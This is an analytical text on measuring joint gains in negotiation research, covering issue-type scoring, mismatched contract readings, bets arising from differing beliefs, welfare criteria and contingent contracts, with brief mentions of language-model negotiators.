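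Negotiators share little information. Drake cites a review by Thompson that put information exchange at less than 10% of bargaining time. Sharing little can cause the fixed-sum error, and it can also result from it, because someone who thinks they already know what the other side wants has no reason to ask. However, in *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997), pairs who shared more information judged each other more accurately only if they had cooperative motives.

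#### Knowing without using it

People and machines can also know what the other side wants and fail to act on it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) examined language models that had information about their partner's preferences. The models often identified the partner's priorities early and explicitly, but joint results improved only modestly, and the informed model did not reliably get a better result for itself.

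In the iron and coal task, a buyer might correctly say that the seller cares about coal but keep offering middle prices on everything. The researcher would record an accurate belief but a low total. A lesson on asking questions would not help this buyer much, because the buyer needs practice in turning the answers into package offers.

### Scoring issue types separately and asking the parties

When payoffs are additive, a researcher can split a pair's joint gain over the compromise deal without any new data:

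joint gain = gain on integrative issues + gain on compatible issues

Distributive issues add nothing. Dividing each part by the most the task allowed gives two scores in place of one.

| Deal | Share of the trading gain | Share of the compatible gain | Overall realised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, I, E, E) | 1,200 / 1,200 = 100% | 0 / 900 = 0% | 57% |
| (D, F, E, A) | 300 / 1,200 = 25% | 900 / 900 = 100% | 57% |

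A pair that signs (A, E, E, E) gets a trading score of 50%, although the seller gave the buyer its best price on iron and received nothing in return. The researcher should therefore also check whether each side gained on the issue that mattered more to it.

Separate scores matter most in tasks where one kind of issue dominates. In the primarily distributive city planning task, for example, nearly all the possible joint gain comes from compatible issues, so "joint gains" reported from that task would mostly measure whether the parties noticed that they agreed on those issues.

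*Team negotiation* reported more than joint profit for its experiment on teams. Teams made more trades, found more compatible interests and exchanged more information than individuals did, and judgements of the other side were more accurate when at least one side was a team. Teams of friends were less accurate than teams of people who were not friends, and reached fewer integrative agreements. These results show that the higher profits came with better understanding, which readers could not have learned from joint profit alone.

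#### What to ask

Researchers should ask each party privately, before the deal is signed if possible, which result the other side wants on each issue and which issues matter most to that side. These questions are easier to answer than a request for 20 payoffs, and they cover what the parties need to know. For example, a buyer who guessed that iron and coal were each worth 1,400 to the seller would be wrong by 600 on both, but the guess would still point towards the right trade because the buyer values iron at 2,000 and coal at 800.

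Researchers can miss a misjudgment if they ask a party only how much the other side earned from the signed deal. A buyer who believes that the seller's payoffs are the reverse of its own will correctly guess that the seller earned 2,000 from (E, E, E). The error appears only when researchers ask about a deal the parties didn't sign. For (A, I, E), the buyer would guess 1,400, but the seller would earn 2,600.

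Confidence ratings may not help much in telling right guesses about a party's top priority from wrong ones. In Li and colleagues' study, the reader's stated confidence averaged 0.54 when it identified the top priority correctly and 0.52 when it did not.

The answers help to explain a low score. Suppose a pair has settled on the middle delivery date:

- If each party thinks the other wants a late date, they probably misunderstood each other.
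- If the seller knows that both want an early date and the buyer does not, the seller may have hidden its preference.
- If both know, the researcher should look for another cause, such as a failed bluff or a rush to finish.

Outside observers can help show whether negotiators overlooked a compatible interest or the conversation didn't reveal it. *They saw a negotiation* found that neutral people who watched a negotiation were more likely to detect compatible interests than the negotiators themselves. When only the observers detect one, the negotiators missed evidence that was in the conversation. If the observers can't find it either, the parties may never have mentioned it, or one of them may have disguised it. The observers should have no stake in the result, because in the same experiments high involvement made people who sided with one party less accurate.

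Asking negotiators partway through about the other side's interests may also improve the deal, since it reminds them that those interests might differ from their own. A researcher can check for this by asking only a random half of the pairs and comparing their scores with the others'.

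## When the parties read the deal or the facts differently

When the parties disagree about what they have signed or what will happen as a result, adding up what each thinks the deal is worth can count gains that cannot both occur. Negotiators usually agree on these things, even when they misjudge each other's interests.

### Two readings of one contract

Suppose the buyer and seller of iron and coal sign (A, I, E), and the contract does not say who pays the 600 shipping cost. Each assumes the other will pay it and so values the deal at 2,600.

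| | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each party understands it | 2,600 | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| If the buyer pays the freight | 2,000 | 2,600 | 4,600 |
| If the seller pays the freight | 2,600 | 2,000 | 4,600 |

Somebody has to pay the 600 for shipping, so no deal can be worth more than 4,600 in total. A researcher who knows the shipping cost would notice that 5,200 is impossible. The error is harder to see when the pair trades less. At (D, F, E) each party expects 2,150, and their total of 4,300 looks plausible although the deal is worth only 3,700. If each party instead expected to pay for shipping itself on (A, I, E), their valuations would add up to 4,000, which is 600 too low.

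Looking at each party's payoff separately does not help, because each party values the deal according to its own reading of it. If both could earn 2,200 elsewhere, both would sign (A, I, E), and whichever had to pay the freight would get 2,000 and regret signing. If they had discussed freight, they could have offset its cost by adjusting the price of sulfur. If the buyer pays for shipping and sulfur moves to level C, each party gets 2,300.

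In the English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the buyers agreed to buy cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship. The buyers refused it and said they had meant the October one. The court found for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the two sides never agreed to the same thing.

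The correct score for a misread deal therefore depends partly on what happens when the parties discover the problem. If a court enforces one reading of the freight contract, the total is 4,600. If it finds no contract, the parties fall back on their reservation values, which add up to 4,400. Legal costs would reduce either figure.

Parties can also agree on the written terms and still expect different things. In *Negotiating the Spirit of the Deal* (2003), Fortgang, Lax and Sebenius call the unwritten understanding behind a deal its social contract. It covers whether the parties are starting a partnership or making a single exchange, and how they will make decisions and handle surprises. A supplier who expects years of further orders may offer a low price on the first one. If the buyer plans to order only once, the total of their expected payoffs will include both the buyer's discount and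 the supplier's profits from later orders that will never come.

### What both sides write down

Laboratory tasks avoid most of this by having the parties record one level for each issue on a form. The letters (A, I, E) refer to the same three prices in both parties' tables, and the payoffs already include any costs. The parties can still disagree about which levels they settled on, particularly if they negotiated in ordinary conversation.

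Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of online workers divided a set of books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth ten points to each person, but the two valued the items differently and saw only their own values. Once one person marked the deal as done, both separately entered the division they thought they had agreed on. If the entries conflicted, both scored zero. If the researchers had instead scored each person by their own entry, two people who claimed the same book would both have earned points for it.

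This rule prevents double counting, but it gives a misunderstanding the same score as a refusal. Participants could stop without a deal after ten turns, and they also scored zero if they did. About 80% of the conversations ended in agreement, and the published figures do not show how many of the rest failed for each reason.

The same ambiguity affects the results for the software that Lewis and colleagues trained on these conversations. One version imitated people. Another had practised bargaining for points and simulated how the conversation might continue before each reply. The table adds the software's average score to the average score of the people it negotiated with.

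| | Reached agreement | Joint score, agreements only | Joint score, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated people | 76.5% | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Practised and planned ahead | 57.2% | 15.1 | 8.8 |

The second version made better deals but fewer of them. If people walked away from its demands, it bargained too hard, but if their entries did not match its own, its messages were unclear. These problems need different solutions, so researchers should report conflicting entries separately from refusals.

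Researchers still use this kind of check, as in the 2026 *PieArena* tests. In the web-domain experiment, by contrast, both people accepted a single text, so their records could not conflict. But the seller might still think a promise to help with the transfer means sending one email, while the buyer thinks it means a day's work. Researchers who let people write their own terms could ask each party privately what the deal requires in a few specific situations, then use each party's answers to calculate a separate total.

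### Betting on different beliefs

Two people can agree on every word of a deal and still disagree about the facts. Suppose they bet 100 on an event that one thinks is 90% likely and the other thinks is 10% likely. The first expects to gain

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80

If two parties bet 100 on whether an event will happen, and one is 90% sure that it will while the other is 90% sure that it won't, each expects to gain 80. Their expected gains add up to 160, but the loser will pay the winner 100, so their actual gains will add up to zero.

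The freight contract is a bet of this kind, though neither party knows it has made one. Raiffa, in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, points out that when people disagree about what a situation will pay, an analyst can treat it as two situations and say that they disagree about the probability of each. Here, the seller pays the freight in one situation and the buyer pays it in the other. Each party is certain of the situation that favors it, and the payoffs total 4,600 in both.

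*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) repeats a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe thought this 90% likely and Bob 10%. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to come out $35 ahead (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35), although together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the pillow.

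Checking whether one deal dominates another also misses the problem. Each man expected to be better off betting, so the bet dominated leaving the pillow alone.

Bets are hard to detect because the arithmetic is the same as for a good trade. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two pairs of people:

- Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples. They swap, so that Alice has both apples and Bob both bananas.
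- Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet their dollars on it.

If Alice values an apple at 2/3 and a banana at 1/3, her fruit is worth 1 before the swap and 4/3 afterwards. Ann's expected money also rises from 1 to 4/3, and Bob and Bill make the same gains. Each pair's total rises from 2 to 8/3. But Alice and Bob both eat the fruit they prefer, while Ann and Bill still have two dollars between them and one of them will have nothing.

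Logrolling works like the fruit swap. A buyer who concedes on coal to gain on iron makes the same calculation as a bettor who gives up money in one possible future to have more in another. But the parties will trade both iron and coal, whereas only one of the two futures will happen.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and that Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil. They accept that this argument will not persuade someone who regards probabilities as only a mathematical description of people's choices. On that view, Ann's probability of two-thirds is no more open to criticism than Alice's liking for apples. But people ask experts how likely something is and criticise each other's forecasts, and they rarely treat tastes in fruit this way.

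### Agreement for opposite reasons

Philosophers and economists had already worried about agreements like this. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their rich neighbour, which an international organisation would pay for. Some expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and end a way of life they consider backward, and they look forward to that. The others treasure that way of life and think the neighbour's businesses have too little interest in their country to threaten it. The two groups agree about the bridge only because they disagree about both its effects and what they want.

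Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Suppose two outcomes are possible, c and c′, and an event E may or may not happen. One plan leads to c if E happens and c′ if it does not. Another does the opposite. A person with probabilities P and utilities U prefers the first plan by

(P(E) − P(not E)) × (U(c) − U(c′))

Both factors are positive for someone who thinks E likely and prefers c, and both are negative for someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers c′. The product is positive in each case, so both people choose the first plan. In the bet of 100, c is the outcome in which the first person wins, and c′ is the outcome in which the second person wins.

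Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for endorsing a choice, and that these should come from the people's own reasons. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for endorsing or opposing the choice. Mongin does not assume that anyone is irrational.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of a duel. Each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. He will want to fight if he thinks his chance of winning, p, is above five-sixths, because then p − 5(1 − p) > 0. Both men can believe their own chance is that high, but their utilities will total 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins.

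They solve this by limiting which agreements society has to respect. Society should be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probability of every outcome of each. This condition does not apply where people disagree about the probabilities. They prove that it holds exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs, although it does not determine the weights.

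The condition therefore does not require anyone to approve of the bet of 100. If society gives the two beliefs equal weight, it puts the probability of the event at 50%, and each person's expected gain is zero. If it gives their money equal weight, their expected gains add up to zero however it weights their beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude only that the men's agreement to fight does not justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

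#### Agreeing on the probabilities may not be enough

Mongin considers a similar restriction and finds a problem with it. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two).

Someone who drew a white ball will put the chance that the number is even at 10%, because the other person would also have to have drawn white. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%. If both say 10%, they agree but are wrong, because an observer who knows the rules can work out that both drew white and the number is certainly even.

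*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the same objection to the condition proposed by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which would require society to follow the probabilities people agree on even when they agree only because they have different private information. In the urn example, the two people can correct the mistake by telling each other their answers, since each then knows what the other drew. Negotiators can do the same by explaining the basis for their forecasts, though they may have reasons to keep it secret.

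### Testing a deal against shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler offer a test that does not require people to agree on anything. A deal passes their no-betting condition if

1. everyone whom it affects prefers it to the alternative, given their own beliefs, and
2. there is at least one belief that would make all of them prefer it if they all held it.

The bet of 100 meets the first requirement but not the second. If both people thought the event had probability p, the first person would expect to gain 100 × (2p − 1) and the second person would expect to lose the same amount. The first person would want the bet only if p were above one half, and the second only if p were below one half.

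By the same reasoning, no shared belief can make everyone want a deal that only moves money among them, provided they start with fixed amounts and nobody likes risk. Each person would trade a fixed sum for an uncertain one only if the uncertain one were higher on average. For all of them to want the deal, the average total would have to rise under the shared belief, but the deal never raises the total, whatever happens.

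The second requirement can also be stated using totals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when every weighting of the parties' utilities gives a higher total in at least one possible future. The bet fails this test with equal weights, since the total is zero in both futures. A researcher scoring negotiations can apply the test without knowing what the parties believe, but needs to know what they would receive in each future.

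#### A disagreement that does no harm

In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks success is 90% likely but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks it is only 30% likely but provides the $1 million in return for half the profit.

If p is the probability of success, Agnes expects to gain 5p million dollars and Barry expects to gain 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1 million. Both expect to gain at any shared estimate of p above one-sixth, so the deal passes. The size of the joint gain is still uncertain, since it is $8.9 million at Agnes's probability and $2.3 million at Barry's. Adding her estimate of her own gain to his estimate of his gives $5.3 million, which neither would accept as the expected value of the deal.

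The no-betting condition can be too lenient, because the shared belief may be one that nobody holds. Abigail and Bart have two units of income each and can put them into a joint project with three possible results:

| Result | Abigail receives | Bart receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Abigail is certain of result 1 and Bart of result 2, so both want to invest. The project passes because both would also invest if they thought the three results equally likely. But both rule out result 3, and in results 1 and 2 their combined payoff falls from four units to three.

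Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*. Everyone must prefer the deal under each person's beliefs. Abigail and Bart's project fails this test, and Agnes and Barry's company passes. If Agnes thought success was 10% likely and Barry thought it was 90% likely, their deal would still satisfy the no-betting condition but fail the stricter test, because Barry would expect to lose $400,000 if he used Agnes's estimate. The stricter test would therefore reject a deal in which an entrepreneur raises money from an investor she thinks is deluded.

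Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting condition may also rule out too much when people are too unsure of the probabilities to settle on a single set.

#### The belief-neutral criterion

Brunnermeier and colleagues instead assume a planner who is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted but does not know whose. The planner therefore calculates each option's expected total by applying the same weighted average of the parties' beliefs to everyone, rather than each party's own beliefs, and repeats this for every possible weighted average. One option is better than another if its expected total is at least as high under every average and higher under at least one.

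For the bet of 100, the expected total is zero under every such belief, so the supposed gain of 160 disappears. If both people care only about expected money, betting is neither better nor worse than not betting, and any cost makes the bet a loss. The pillow bet loses $50 under every belief. A dislike of risk has a similar effect. If losing 100 hurts each person as much as losing 150 would hurt someone indifferent to risk, the bet of 100 loses 50 whoever wins.

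Brunnermeier and colleagues also give a version that does not depend on how a planner weights the two men. A deal is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for at least one party and worse for none. Under Joe's belief, the pillow bet is worth $35 to him and −$85 to Bob. Both would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. Under Bob's belief, both would do better if Joe paid Bob instead.

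| Deal | Sum of the parties' own expected gains | Expected total under averages of their beliefs | No-betting condition | Belief-neutral total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet of 100 | 160 | 0 | Fails | Unchanged |
| Pillow bet | $70 | −$50 | Fails | Worse |
| Agnes and Barry's company | $5.3 million | $2.3 million to $8.9 million | Passes | Better |
| Abigail and Bart's project | 2 | −1 | Passes | Worse |

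The two approaches also differ in what a failure means. A bet that fails the no-betting condition is not an improvement, but the condition does not rank leaving the pillow alone above the bet, because both men prefer to bet. The belief-neutral criterion ranks leaving the pillow alone higher, which is more useful to a regulator but more paternalistic, as Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires evidence that the parties were betting because of mistaken beliefs. Joe and Bob may instead have thought the fun was worth $50, which a planner could check by asking them.

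The criterion sometimes gives no answer. Suppose Bob were 90% sure that the pillow contained poison, and that destroying a poisonous pillow would bring a $100 benefit and the pillow would not need replacing. The bet would then have an expected total of −$35 under Joe's belief and $85 under Bob's. Whether to cut the pillow open would depend on which of them was right.

### Contingent contracts

These economists distrust deals based on different forecasts, but negotiation analysts often recommend them. In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), Lax and Sebenius treat different forecasts as a source of joint gains, as Raiffa does. A contingent contract, whose terms depend on a future event, lets each side bet on its own forecast. Such contracts can create value and are sometimes the only way to reach a deal.

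Suppose a firm is for sale while it waits for a licence. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| | Licence granted | Licence refused |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the owner if she keeps the firm | 100 | 20 |
| Worth to the buyer | 120 | 40 |

The buyer can make better use of the firm and values it at 20 more than the owner does, whether or not the licence is granted. But no fixed price suits both, because the owner thinks the licence is 90% likely, which makes the firm worth 92 to her, and the buyer thinks it is 10% likely, which makes the firm worth 48 to him.

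They can agree on a price of 110 if the licence comes through and 30 if it does not. Each then gains 10 in either case, so the total gain is 20 whatever anyone believes. The contract therefore secures a real gain that their disagreement was blocking.

They could also agree on 150 and 10. The owner would then gain 50 with a licence and lose 10 without one, while the buyer would lose 30 with a licence and gain 30 without one.

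| Price if granted / refused | Owner's expected gain, by her forecast | Buyer's expected gain, by his forecast | Sum | Actual total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 / 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 150 / 10 | 44 | 24 | 68 | 20 |

Both parties prefer the second contract, but the extra 48 comes entirely from betting on the licence. The buyer pays 40 more than under the first contract if the licence comes through and 20 less if it does not, and the firm is worth no more to either party.

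To separate the two parts, a researcher should calculate the total gain in each possible future before applying anyone's probabilities. Here the total is 20 in both futures, so any expected gain above 20 comes from the parties' bet on which future will occur. If the total differs between futures, as it does for Agnes and Barry, the researcher can report the expected total under each party's probabilities.

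The 150 / 10 contract passes the no-betting condition when the alternative is no sale, because both parties would want it at any shared probability between one-sixth and one-half. In that range, the real gain of 20 is large enough to outweigh what either party expects to lose on the bet. The researcher can detect the bet with this condition only by comparing the second contract with the first. The owner would want to switch at any probability above one-third and the buyer at any probability below it, so no shared probability would make both want to switch.

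#### Sharing risk

A contract that only moves money can still create value if one side is less able to bear a loss. Suppose a fire would cost a workshop owner 100 and put her out of business, which would cost another 150. An insurer offers to cover the 100, which would keep her in business, for a premium of 30.

| | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Owner without insurance | 0 | −250 |
| Owner with insurance | −30 | −30 |
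| Insurer | +30 | −70 |
| Total gain from insurance | 0 | 150 |

The owner thinks a fire is 20% likely and the insurer thinks it is 10% likely. Each expects to gain 20, for a total of 40. That total exaggerates the expected joint gain, which is only 15 at the insurer's probability and 30 at the owner's. But both would still want the policy if they agreed on any probability between 12% and 30%. Unlike Joe and Bob, who gave up certain amounts to take on a risk, the workshop owner already had a risk and passed it to someone who could bear it more easily.

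Many real contracts involve both risk sharing and different probability estimates. Raiffa describes an oil driller, George, who is short of cash and asks a speculator, Lloyd, to share a venture with five possible results, from a loss of $70,000 to a profit of $200,000. They must decide how to divide the money in each case. George will want Lloyd to bear most of the losses. They also disagree about how likely the results are. George puts a loss of $20,000 at 13% and the profit of $200,000 at 10%, while Lloyd puts them at 20% and 5%.

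Suppose they change an existing plan so that Lloyd gets $10,000 more if they lose $20,000 and George gets $20,000 more if they make $200,000. George expects to gain $700 from the change by his own probabilities, and Lloyd expects to gain $1,000 by his. Raiffa counts a change as a joint gain if each man thinks it improves his own prospects, so this change counts if they care only about expected money. But the venture earns the same amount as before in every case.

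Raiffa's standard makes sense for an adviser who wants to know what the two men will sign, but it is a poor measure of how much they have gained together.

#### What a bet can reveal

Bets can still be useful in a negotiation because they show whether people believe their own forecasts. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* recommends contingent contracts partly because they expose deceptive claims. A truthful negotiator should be happy to accept the bet or to adjust it only slightly.

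Suppose the firm's owner privately agrees with the buyer that the licence is only 10% likely, but says 90% to push up a fixed price. She would still accept the 110 / 30 contract, which gives her 10 in either case, but she should refuse the 150 / 10 contract, under which she would expect to lose 4. Her refusal would be some evidence that she doesn't believe the 90% figure, though she might refuse only because she dislikes risk.

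*It's a Bet!* argues that negotiators are most likely to write contingent agreements when they thoroughly explore how to build on their differences. A test of whether such exploration also raises joint gains could depend on how the researcher scored the contracts. If the researcher valued each side's terms by that side's own forecast, a pair that signed the 150 / 10 contract would score more than three times as high as a pair that signed the 110 / 30 contract. The two pairs would tie if the researcher instead added both sides' payoffs in each possible future.
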